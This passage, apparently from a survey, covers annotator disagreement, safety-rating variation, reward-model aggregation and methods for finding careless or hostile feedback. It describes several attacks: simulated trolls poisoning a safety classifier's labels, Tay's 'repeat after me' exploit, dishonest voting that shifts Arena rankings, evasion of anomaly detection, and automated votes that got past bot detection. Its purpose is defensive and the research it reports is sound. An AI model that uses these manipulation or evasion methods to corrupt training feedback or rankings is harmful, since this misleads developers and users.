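Aroyo and Welty (2015) argue in *Truth Is a Lie* that disagreement is information. They asked online workers which relation between two medical terms a sentence expressed. One sentence stated that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, and the workers all chose the same relation. Another mentioned that when antibiotics were scarce, people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Some workers inferred that antibiotics treat typhus, and others chose a different relation. The spread of answers therefore measured how clearly each sentence expressed the relation, and a majority vote would have hidden that difference in clarity. The spread settled at about 15 workers per sentence.

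Aroyo and Welty also found that detailed guidelines removed disagreement without improving the labels, because the guidelines forced annotators into choices they didn't believe in. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates plausible differences between labels from errors such as lapses of attention. She avoids calling these differences "disagreement" because the word implies that only one side can be right. She wants dataset makers to publish every annotator's label instead of only the majority label, but acknowledges that nobody has a settled way to tell variation from error.

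The practical argument for a single label is that a deployed model must either answer a request or refuse it, and its developer must be able to explain why. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive annotation, which records what each person believes, from prescriptive annotation, in which everyone applies one written rule. They advise dataset makers to choose one deliberately. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) cites content moderation as a task suited to prescriptive annotation. Under a written rule, similar cases get the same label, outsiders can read and challenge the rule, and a rater who departs from it has made a mistake that others can check.

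Public feedback is descriptive even if the developer wants otherwise, because users follow no guidelines. Developers can therefore use it to learn what people want from a model, but not to check whether the model followed a rule that users never read.

### How safety ratings vary with background

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the DICES dataset to record differences in how people judge the safety of chatbot replies. It contains 1,340 conversations, in two sets, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. For the smaller set, of 350 conversations, the researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, all of whom rated the last reply in every conversation. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. Most projects collect three to five. Raters answered 16 questions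 about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made their overall verdict "unsafe". About 60% of verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

Safety experts labelled the same conversations, and the majority of raters disagreed with them on 34%. In 30% of conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes can't easily explain this imbalance, because they mostly cancel out across 104 raters. The experts, who write rating guidelines professionally, probably applied a stricter standard or recognised risks that other people missed.

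Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed these ratings and those of the other 990 conversations. The analysis used 252 raters from the United States and India. In one conversation, a person proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would wait. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 safe. The share who called it unsafe was 70% among Black raters and 36% among White raters.

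These percentages come from 23 Black and 25 White raters, and chance alone would produce a gap this wide in a few of the 350 conversations. But the history of lynching in the United States gives Black raters an obvious reason to take the reply more seriously, so this difference is probably real.

Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender had a clear effect on its own, but some combinations of the two did. By the study's estimate, East Asian women were about half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more cautious than White raters. Age had a clear effect, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. A developer who looked only at average differences between racial groups could have concluded that race didn't matter and missed the conversations where it affected ratings.

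Homan and colleagues' simplest model gave each rater a general level of strictness and each conversation a general level of risk. Together these explained about 59% of the variation in ratings. The rest includes both mistakes and sincere reactions that a particular rater had to a particular conversation. Telling them apart would require asking the same person to rate the same conversation again. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that more work is needed to distinguish sincere disagreement from noise in the DICES dataset.

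### Whether a committee of reward models can find the errors

Asking people again is expensive, so some researchers use reward models to look for bad labels. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) checked the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset against eight highly ranked reward models. All eight agreed with the human label in 37% of cases, and four to seven agreed in another 37%. Three or fewer agreed in the remaining 26%, including 7% where none did.

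To find out why, three new annotators rejudged 40 pairs from each of these four groups and explained their choices. They could also rate both responses as good or both as bad. Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the pairs where all eight reward models and most of the new annotators opposed the original label to clear mistakes. For example, a user asked for date ideas other than board games, and the original annotator chose a reply that suggested board games again. Where the new annotators disagreed with one another, mistakes accounted for only 2% of cases, while subjective requests, different criteria and different thresholds accounted for 94%.

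A committee can therefore find many real errors, but it can't distinguish them from labels that reflect unpopular tastes. In another pair where all eight models contradicted the human label, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The annotator preferred a reply suggesting that the user ask the dog. Yeh and colleagues consider this reply plainly worse, but the annotator may have found it funny.

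Suppose 80% of people prefer long answers to a certain kind of question, 20% prefer short ones, and everyone clicks the wrong button 5% of the time. The short answer then gets 23% of the votes: 19% from people who prefer it and 4% from people who misclicked. If all eight reward models have learned to score long answers higher, their scores contradict all of these votes equally. Flipping the votes would correct the misclicks but also misrecord the real preferences of the 19%. On a factual question where everybody wants the correct answer, a vote that all eight models contradict would nearly always be a mistake.

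Adding more reward models doesn't solve the problem of telling real disagreement from error, since models trained on similar judgements can all reproduce the majority's preferences. Disagreement among the models is a little more useful. Yeh and colleagues often found subjective requests among the preference pairs on which the models disagreed.

Yeh and colleagues cleaned the dataset by flipping every label that all eight reward models opposed and dropping the harmlessness comparisons where only one to three models agreed with the label. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data for 77% of 100 prompts. However, GPT-4o, another AI model, judged the answers, and nobody asked people with minority tastes whether the new model suited them. The result is good evidence that cleaning improved the answers by GPT-4o's standard, but not that all the flipped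 labels were errors. It would be safer to ask annotators to look again when every reward model disagrees with them, as Yeh and colleagues also suggest.

### What a single score does with disagreement

Even without errors, a developer has to combine conflicting preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied how a standard reward model does this. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the voter is or which criterion they had in mind. They proved that with enough data, and if people compare every pair of responses equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the responses by their average win rate against all the others, a rule known in elections as the Borda count.

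This can rank a different response first than a majority would. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows how often the response in each row wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

Among three responses, A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting one Bradley–Terry score to each response gives B 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. With these scores, A should win only 42% of votes against B, but it wins 60%.

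B is a reasonable choice, because nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of users rank A last. But a developer who trains on these votes gets this compromise instead of A, the majority's favourite, without having deliberately chosen it.

The winner also depends on which pairs users see and how often. If users only compared A with B, A would come first. If they compare all three, and see A with C as often as B with C, A overtakes B once more than half of the comparisons are between A and B. Including C helps B because users always prefer B to C but prefer C to A 40% of the time. A developer could therefore move B ahead of A by generating more weak imitations of B, without any user changing their mind. A's supporters could also change the result by pretending to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40% and make A the winner.

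A real reward model predicts scores from text and is never trained on every pair, so it follows this rule only approximately. In an experiment with artificial data, Siththaranjan and colleagues found that the learned scores closely matched the rule.

Votes also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families. Suppose that mentioning the grant takes 1 point of benefit from each of the 80% who don't need it and gives 50 points to each of the other 20%. The average gain is 9.2 points, but an answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of votes to one that doesn't. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. But giving more weight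 to strong feelings would let a small group with extreme demands outweigh everyone else.

A standard reward model's scores don't show which responses people dispute either. In a study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores was a sign that annotators disagreed. They measured how often a random disputed pair had a smaller gap than a random agreed pair, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. The rate was 44% to 49% for their Bradley–Terry models, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's, and 40% and 49% for two leading reward models. During training, a model can therefore get as large a reward for satisfying one side of a dispute as for giving an answer that everyone prefers.

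### How to find the cause of a disagreement

The simplest test is to ask the same person again. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of responses twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were less stable than strong ones, so the researchers tested models only on strong preferences.

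A figure like this helps to interpret disagreement between people. If someone picks the response they really prefer 80% of the time, two independent choices will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Two such people with identical tastes would therefore agree 68% of the time, and two with opposite tastes would agree 32% of the time. If different people actually agree on 59% of pairs, their tastes differ on about a quarter of them, because 0.75 × 68% + 0.25 × 32% = 59%. The rest of the disagreement is inconsistency. The 68% is a rough figure because it is based on only ten people, and a developer would need to measure it for its own users.

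In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated an identical exchange more than once and changed the score by at least 15 points out of 100. They judged that in 57% of these cases the person had no real preference to report. One participant, for example, rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. In another 32%, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, with a different consideration in mind each time. One participant gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages cover only people who changed their scores, so they don't show how common such ratings are overall.

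Discarding inconsistent raters can also bias the results. In a second dataset, of harm ratings for prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points higher on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Careful people may see more harm, but the filter may also favour people who make no distinctions, since someone who rates everything 100 is perfectly consistent. The researchers did not test whether filtering improves a reward model.

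Two people can also rate consistently while interpreting the question differently, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Asking raters for their reasons can reveal this. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), annotators labelled how the meanings of two sentences were related and explained each label. They then judged whether each label and its explanation made sense together, producing 7,732 judgements on 1,933 explanations for 500 items. The study treated disagreement as legitimate when each of the differing labels had a valid explanation, and counted a label with no valid explanation as an error. GPT-4 distinguished errors from legitimate variation better than the other automatic methods, but worse than people did.

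Most users won't explain their ratings, but a developer can ask a small sample to do so. The developer can check a complaint that an answer gave the wrong tax deadline, but a complaint that it was too long to read on a phone is a preference, with no factual error to correct. People also invent reasons for hasty choices, so a reason is more convincing if the person makes the same choice again later.

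Developers can also check whether disagreement follows group lines by comparing how often people agree within a group and across groups. They should then test any difference on new people and new responses, since comparing enough groups is likely to turn up a difference by chance. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to remove noise while keeping systematic disagreements between groups. The model recovered the right labels better than traditional methods, but this test used artificial data for which the researchers knew the answers.

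Annotators' backgrounds may be a weak guide to how they label. *Who and What?* (2026) concluded that differences between labels may come largely from how individuals react to particular texts, more than from the annotators' characteristics. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found stable habits of judgement in its case study, with certain pairs of annotators consistently agreeing or disagreeing. A developer could therefore look for annotators who judge alike, whatever their age or race. Disagreement that doesn't follow group lines may still be sincere, and a filter that removes everyone who departs from the majority would also remove honest dissenters.

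### Ways to train on disagreement

One option is to keep the whole distribution of labels. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict both the average score and how widely people's scores would vary. These models predicted annotators' choices as accurately as standard ones and were better at spotting disputed pairs, choosing correctly 58% to 62% of the time. A version that predicted the chance of each score from 1 to 5 reached 65%. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead trains a small set of reward models to match how people's preferences split. If 30% of people prefer one response to another, about 30% of the models should score it higher.

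Keeping the distribution of scores lets a developer be cautious about disputed responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, where some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of judgement scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks. A model that predicted a distribution of scores did so for 32% when the researchers ranked answers by the average score, but for only 13% when they ranked by a near-worst score, so the improvement came from the cautious ranking. With that ranking, the model's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. A developer who wants creative writing might prefer to rank by a near-best score, since a poem that some people love may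 be better than one that nobody dislikes.

Separate reward models for different groups can protect minority preferences. *PAFO* (2026) starts from a reward model trained on everyone's data, which tends to learn the majority's preferences, and further trains a separate copy on each minority group's data. This makes sense if the groups are stable and the developer knows who belongs to them. Often the developer doesn't know, and people may disagree with members of their own group as much as with people in other groups.

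*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) models individuals instead. The method learns a small set of shared reward functions and gives each annotator their own mixture of them, such as mostly brevity with a little warmth. A jury drawn from these simulated annotators then makes collective decisions. Because the functions are shared, each person can supply less data, but the method still needs several judgements from them under a stable identifier.

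A developer can also give each user what that user prefers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that if 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, training on the average gives everyone direct answers and fails the 40%. Personalisation suits length, format and technical depth, where one person's choice doesn't affect anyone else, but it doesn't suit facts, because the model would confirm false beliefs for users who like to hear them confirmed.

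Personalisation is also hard to do well. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that reward models trained to judge personalised responses had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings, and that trained annotators agreed only moderately with each other. The paper suggests that the best judge is the person the response is for. But a user who has given a thumbs up or down to three responses has told the developer very little, and may not have a settled preference. Letting users choose shorter answers in a setting would often be more reliable than guessing from those ratings.

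Written policies are most justified for contested questions about safety or other people's interests. A user who wants instructions for harming someone shouldn't get them just because their personal reward model predicts that they would be satisfied. Zhang and colleagues give examples of such policies, including refusing if anyone thinks an answer would be unsafe and asking for clarification when a request is ambiguous. The first is very cautious, since in a large enough group someone will object to almost anything. A developer could require more objections before refusing, or let experts decide after seeing where the public disagrees.

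The developer then has to keep preference scores from overriding the policy. Zhang and colleagues found that an AI judge picked a winner in 74% of disputed pairs, about as often as in undisputed pairs. They also examined the 50 most disputed prompts in WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. In 21 of them, one model answered and another refused, and the test's AI judge always preferred the answer, even though a policy might have required the refusal. Developers should grade such cases against the policy and leave them out of the reward model's preference data.

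## Finding careless, playful and hostile contributors

A developer who wants to keep sincere disagreement still has to deal with ratings that don't reflect the rater's opinion. People give such ratings for different reasons, and the damage these ratings do also varies.

Careless contributors click without reading. If a share r of votes is random, a response that would otherwise win with probability P wins with probability (1 − r)P + r/2. With 10% random votes, an 80% win rate falls to 77%, so the better response still wins most of the time.

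Playful contributors try to make the model produce something absurd or offensive, as happened in about a quarter of BlenderBot 3's conversations. Many of them rate honestly, but some click thumbs-up because the trick worked.

Other people mislabel on purpose, for instance by marking insults as safe. If 10% of votes are deliberately wrong, the 80% win rate falls to 74%, which is twice the drop that the same number of random votes would cause.

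People with a stake in the result, such as employees of a company that wants its model to rank higher, need to lie only about the responses that affect them. The rest of their ratings can be honest, so their accuracy record may look excellent. Their false votes also favor the same outcome, so they don't cancel out as random clicks do.

### What happened to Tay

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman. The company took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. The evidence only partly supports the common view that Tay proves users can corrupt a model by talking to it.

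Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets. Many of the worst just repeated users' words, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016). Tay would repeat whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me", which a bot can do without learning anything. In *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi*, Walker (2016) blames this behavior on badly conceived programming.

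Tay posted other offensive tweets without such a request. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that he had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. But *TayAndYou*, an analysis on the website Smerity.com, argues that most of the replies that drew attention were near-copies of older tweets. If so, they came from data Microsoft had collected before the launch.

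Microsoft had advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, and later described the inappropriate replies as part of the bot's learning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that a spokesperson also blamed a coordinated effort by some users. None of these statements explains whether the conversations changed the underlying model, and *TayAndYou* says it is entirely possible that they didn't. Users provoked Tay on purpose, and Microsoft failed to check what the bot posted. But it is unknown whether hostile users retrained it, so Tay is weak evidence about the danger of training on public feedback.

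### Simulated helpers and trolls

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested that danger with SafetyMix, a benchmark that measures how well a classifier learns to recognise unsafe messages when some of the people who label its training data are unreliable. They started with 30,000 messages that crowdworkers had written, 10% of them unsafe. Half of the messages were ordinary, and the crowdworkers had written the other half to fool a classifier, for example with an insult that contained no swear words.

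The researchers divided messages among simulated users, about ten per user. Half of the users were helpers, who always gave the correct label. The other half were trolls of a single type, which varied from one experiment to the next.

| Troll type | Messages | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Master | Hard to judge | Wrong 80% of the time |
| Lazy | Ordinary | Random 80% of the time |
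| Safe | Both kinds | Always "safe" |
| Unsafe | Both kinds | Always "unsafe" |
| Gaslight | Hard to judge and all unsafe | Always "safe" |

Each experiment used only 200 training messages, which kept the task difficult. Ju and colleagues then tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. They averaged its accuracy on safe messages with its accuracy on unsafe ones, so a classifier that labelled every message safe would have an error rate of 50%.

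Their filters look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. The researchers split the training messages into several parts, trained a classifier on all but one, and used it to predict the labels in the part left out. They repeated this for each part, so every message had a prediction that its own label hadn't influenced.

A single-example filter removes or flips each label that contradicts its prediction. A whole-user filter discards all of a user's labels if they contradict the predictions too often. A combined filter discards all labels from the worst users, then removes contradicted labels from everyone else.

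Another filter gives each label a score that also depends on the user's other labels:

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the classifier gave to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose f is 0.6 and α is 0.5. The score is then 0.75 if g is 0.9, but 0.40 if g is 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter would keep the label in the first case and remove it in the second.

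The last method, soft bootstrapping, keeps all the data and trains the classifier on a blend of the user's label and the classifier's own prediction. The table gives the final classifier's error rate in per cent.

| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 31 | 29 | 16 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| Flip single labels | 6 | 23 | 20 | 11 | 18 | 17 | 29 |
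| Remove single labels | 5 | 19 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 21 | 31 |
| Soft bootstrapping | 4 | 24 | 28 | 19 | 16 | 19 | 21 |
| Remove whole users | 6 | 23 | 23 | 13 | 20 | 21 | 38 |
| Combined | 5 | 12 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 28 |
| Score with user's other labels | 4 | 15 | 14 | 9 | 17 | 21 | 30 |
| Perfect removal | 4 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Ordinary trolls raised the error from 4% to 31%, and the combined filter brought it down to 12%. Perfect removal, which uses the researchers' knowledge of who the trolls are, brought it down to 8%. The error stayed above 4% because removing the trolls leaves less data to learn from.

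A user's other labels help because a single surprising label may be an honest judgement of a difficult message, but repeated ones are more suspicious. Suppose the classifier's predictions are right 80% of the time, so that they contradict 20% of a helper's labels and 68% of an ordinary troll's. A filter that removes each contradicted label would lose a fifth of the helpers' labels and miss about a third of the trolls'. A filter that flags anyone with at least five contradicted labels out of ten would catch 94% of the trolls and wrongly flag only 3% of the helpers. In SafetyMix, discarding whole users worked less well than this calculation suggests, partly because it also removes the trolls' correct labels.

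### When filtering makes things worse

Against gaslight trolls, every filter that removed or flipped labels raised the error, from 21% without a filter to between 28% and 38%. Soft bootstrapping left it at 21%.

The likely reason is that the filters learn what a normal label looks like from the same data that the trolls have corrupted. Suppose there are 200 messages, half of them from gaslight trolls, and 10% of the helpers' messages are unsafe. The trolls provide 100 unsafe messages marked "safe", and the helpers provide only 10 marked "unsafe". Most unsafe text in these data is therefore labeled "safe", so the helpers' correct labels look like mistakes. A filter that removes them deletes the few examples that could have taught the classifier to recognize unsafe text.

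The study's figures for the single-example filters fit this explanation. Only 29% of the labels they picked out came from gaslight trolls, who supplied half of the data, so choosing labels at random would have done better. The whole-user filter's result is harder to explain, because everything it removed came from trolls, yet it had the highest error. Ju and colleagues don't account for this, but they suggest more generally that the filters struggled because nobody had labelled the difficult unsafe messages correctly.

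The Dawid–Skene method also has this weakness when most contributors are wrong in the same way. To avoid it, a developer needs evidence that the public can't influence, such as gold items or a classifier trained on labels from people the developer trusts.

Ju and colleagues took the second approach when they tested their filters on real users' messages to BlenderBot 3. Three crowdworkers judged each of 527 messages from 81 conversations, and the filters used an existing safety classifier. Scoring each message together with the same user's other messages identified bad messages better than scoring it alone. However, the test measured how well the filters detected bad messages, not false ratings, and the BlenderBot 3 audit found that people who write rude messages often complain sincerely.

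SafetyMix also differs from a real product in ways that influence the size of the effects. Few developers will find that half their contributors are trolls, and most will have far more than 200 examples. On the other hand, the simulated trolls never changed their behaviour to avoid a filter. Each classifier was also trained only once, so Ju and colleagues did not test whether errors would build up if a model kept learning from its users.

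### Why a few votes can change a ranking

A few bad votes can affect a ranking more than they affect a trained model. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced some of about 55,000 Arena votes on 64 models with random votes and recalculated the ranking. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b rose from 39th place to 34th and Mistral-7b fell from 36th to 41st, while Llama-2-7b stayed in 21st. With 1%, only Mistral-7b moved, by two places.

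Random votes don't favour any model, so these movements came from luck. Together, the three models appeared in less than 10% of the data, so they had fewer than 2,000 votes each on average. If 190 of a model's 1,900 votes become random, about 95 will change. Some changes help the model and others hurt it, typically leaving a net gain or loss of about 10 wins. That moves its win rate by half a percentage point, enough to swap places with a model that has nearly the same score.

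In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues removed votes instead of changing them.

 

They looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model in first place. They estimated how much each vote changed the gap between two models' scores, then dropped the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley–Terry model to confirm the result.

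On Arena, dropping 2 of 57,477 votes, or about 0.003%, was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. Dropping three changed the top five. In each of the two votes, the second-place version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Such losses have a large effect on the rankings because the ranking formula gives them a low probability.

This is a worst case, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. It also doesn't show that either vote was dishonest. The leader changed mainly because the top two scores were very close. A ranking of professional basketball teams, based on game results instead of votes, was fragile too, and dropping 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change its leader. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was much sturdier. Huang and colleagues had to drop 92 of its 3,355 judgements to change the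 leader. They credit the experts and the questions, but MT-bench also compares only six models, which leaves more room for wide gaps between them.

A swap in rank between two nearly equal models matters a great deal to the companies that made them, but two votes among 57,477 barely change what a reward model learns from the same data. Even if 10% of the votes were random, they would do limited harm as long as they were spread evenly. They would shrink a score gap of 1, which means a 73% chance of winning, to about 0.89, and the better response would still score higher.

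False ratings are more dangerous to a trained model when they are concentrated on one topic. Suppose 400 of a million ratings concern a rare illness and 300 of those are false. The false ratings are only 0.03% of the data, but they are three quarters of the reward model's training data on that illness. They would hardly change a ranking of whole models. Neither ranking study measured this kind of damage. SafetyMix did train a classifier, but it used a far higher share of false labels.

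Votes cast to influence a ranking can also end up in training data. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* offers companies early access to votes on their own models' answers if they want to improve those models.

### Defences against manipulation

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study carried out with Arena's developers, estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change Arena's ranking. Its simulations used a copy of about 1.7 million past votes. Moving one of the top five models by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, depending on the model and the direction. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Models near the bottom had fewer votes and were easier to move, and one rose four places with 381 dishonest votes.

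The manipulator would also have to send many prompts without voting, because Arena chooses the models at random and the target model seldom appears. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took about 206,000 prompts. This extra activity gives the site much more opportunity to detect the manipulation. At the time, Arena knew of no actual attempt to manipulate its leaderboard.

No defence can stop someone willing to pay enough real people to vote, so the researchers judged defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack. Requiring an account makes each identity more expensive, especially if it needs a phone number. Most honest users already have one, but some will leave or behave differently when they are no longer anonymous, so a login can reduce fraud while making self-selection worse.

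Requiring accounts works better with rate limits. With a limit of 100 prompts per account, an attack that needs 206,000 prompts would need 2,060 accounts. The study suggests that a site could set the limit at the median user's activity, but this would restrict almost half of the honest users, including the most enthusiastic ones. Asking users to prove they are human before each vote also makes an attack more expensive, but it interrupts everyone and probably discourages people who were only mildly interested in voting. Such tests aren't completely reliable. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got 100 automated votes past Arena's bot detection, all of them ties to avoid favouring any model.

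Anomaly detection compares each user's votes with those of past users and flags anyone whose pattern would be very unlikely for an honest person. In the simulations, this method caught crude manipulators, but not those who voted in line with the public ranking whenever they had no stake in the result. The researchers found that a site could catch more of them by publishing slightly altered scores, because their votes would then reflect the errors, though this would also make the public leaderboard less accurate.

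A developer can also cap how many ratings from each person enter the training data. This limits the damage that any one account can do, but it also discards ratings from honest enthusiasts. Another option is to hold feedback for a few weeks before using it, because a sudden burst of similar ratings is easier to recognise afterwards and staff have time to investigate. Tay had no such delay between what users wrote and what it posted. Holding feedback also delays genuine complaints about a new fault, so the developer should let staff read complaints at once and delay only their use in training.

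### Honest people who look like trolls

Most of these filters treat unusual ratings as suspicious. For example, someone who uses a screen reader may dislike answers full of tables and headings. If most people like that formatting, this user's votes will repeatedly contradict the predictions, and a whole-user filter will remove all of the user's votes.

Agreement is an especially poor test of whether contributors are careful when the questions are open-ended. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students were keen, had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. They rated five aspects of the answers, including reasoning and writing style, for four pairs of models. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected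 by chance. It was below 0.1 in 15 of the 20 cases, so this measure would hardly have distinguished these careful students from people clicking at random.

Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing users' overall rankings of models instead, since people who disagree about single answers tend to agree more about which models are better. This method requires many votes from each user and would still penalise someone whose needs favour a different model.

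Even a filter that seldom flags honest users can remove more of them than bad users, because there are so many more honest users. In an early trial, Arena's developers applied an anomaly test to 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 ordinary users. At its stricter setting, the test flagged 13 of the first group and one of the second. If the same rates held on a site with 10,000 users, 5% of them bad, the test would flag 260 bad users and 380 honest ones. The trial was too small to establish these rates precisely, but a developer needs to know how common bad users are before choosing a filter, since that affects how many of the people it removes are honest.

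SafetyMix shows when a filter is worth using even though it also removes good examples. Against ordinary trolls, the combined filter found 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of what it removed was bad. It still cut the error from 31% to 12%, because half of the users were trolls. When there were no trolls, the same filter raised the error from 4% to 5%.

A developer can measure how often the filter wrongly removes users by having reviewers assess a random sample of the users it removed, mixed with a sample of those it kept. The reviewers see each user's conversations and ratings, but not the filter's decision, and judge whether the user was sincere, careless or hostile, or whether there is too little evidence to tell.

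Suppose a filter removes 5,000 of 100,000 users, and reviewers examine 400 removed users and 400 kept ones. They judge 120 of the removed users (30%) to be sincere, which suggests the filter wrongly removed about 1,500 people. They also find 8 bad contributors among the kept users (2%), which suggests the filter missed about 1,900, though this estimate is rough because it is based on only eight people. By these estimates, the filter caught about 65% of bad contributors and removed 1.6% of sincere ones.

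Even if the filter wrongly removes only 1.6% of honest users, most of them may belong to one group. If Spanish speakers are 5% of honest users and 30% of those wrongly removed, the filter has removed about 9.5% of honest Spanish speakers and 1.2% of other honest users. The developer should break the results down by language, country and type of use, and review more people from small groups.

Reviewers may share the majority's tastes and mistake a dissenter for a troll, so it helps to retest some of the removed users with a few pairs of responses they have already rated and some factual gold items. Someone who clicks at random will often contradict their earlier choices and fail the gold items. Someone who mislabels on purpose may be consistent but will fail the gold items, unless they recognise the items as a test. A sincere dissenter will usually repeat their choices and pass the gold items,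 and the developer can then restore their ratings.

People with a stake in the result can pass both tests, because they have no reason to lie about a sum or a summary. To find them, the developer has to check whether their votes change when a particular company or product is involved. Even then, a customer who sincerely prefers one company's model may vote the same way as an employee who was told to favor it.

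## Choosing how to use the feedback in training

Once a developer has removed the bad feedback it can find, it still has to decide how much influence to give the rest. For example, it could treat a thousand complaints as a reason to look for a bug, or use them to change the model's behaviour directly. The table lists five uses, starting with the one that gives users the least influence.

| Use | What the feedback determines | What the data must provide |
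|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Which answers staff look at | Enough true complaints to repay the reading |
| Supplying prompts | What trusted judges label | Prompts that resemble actual use |
| Selecting training examples | Which answers the model imitates, or which ones someone rewrites | Selected examples that are better for training than random ones |
| Training a reward model | The score of every answer, rated or not | Ratings that are right on average for each topic, and trusted labels to test them against |
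| Training directly on ratings | Which answers become more or less likely | Many ratings, most of them individually right |

Finding faults needs the least reliable feedback, because staff check each complaint before they change anything, so a false one only wastes their time. Going by the BlenderBot 3 audit, about 62 of every 100 messages that users mark "off topic" will be bad, compared with 17 or 18 of every 100 unrated messages. But staff can't use the complaints to tell how common a fault is, or to find faults that users didn't notice.

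When users only supply prompts, the developer doesn't need their ratings. It can draw prompts from every conversation, including those of people who never click a button, and ask trusted judges to label the answers. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Similarly, after Meta released BlenderBot 3, Xu and colleagues had crowdworkers label messages from the public conversations and added these to the training data of Meta's safety classifier. On such conversations, the classifier's F1 score, which combines how many unsafe messages it catches with how many of the messages it flags are unsafe, rose from 51 to 98 out of 100. That overstates the gain, because the old classifier had been running during the release, so the unsafe messages left in the data were ones it had missed. But the old classifier had scored up to 94 on conversations that crowdworkers invented, so real conversations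 clearly contained something that the invented ones lacked.

Using feedback to select training examples gives users more say. A developer might train the model to imitate answers that users praised. It might instead have an expert or a stronger model write better versions of answers that users complained about, in which case users choose only which answers to replace.

Each rating used to train a reward model also affects how it scores answers that nobody rated. The developer can test the reward model against trusted labels before using it, and can mix in other data if it does badly. Training directly on the ratings doesn't allow this test, because each rating itself makes the model more or less likely to give the rated answer.

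### What BlenderBot 3x gained from user ratings

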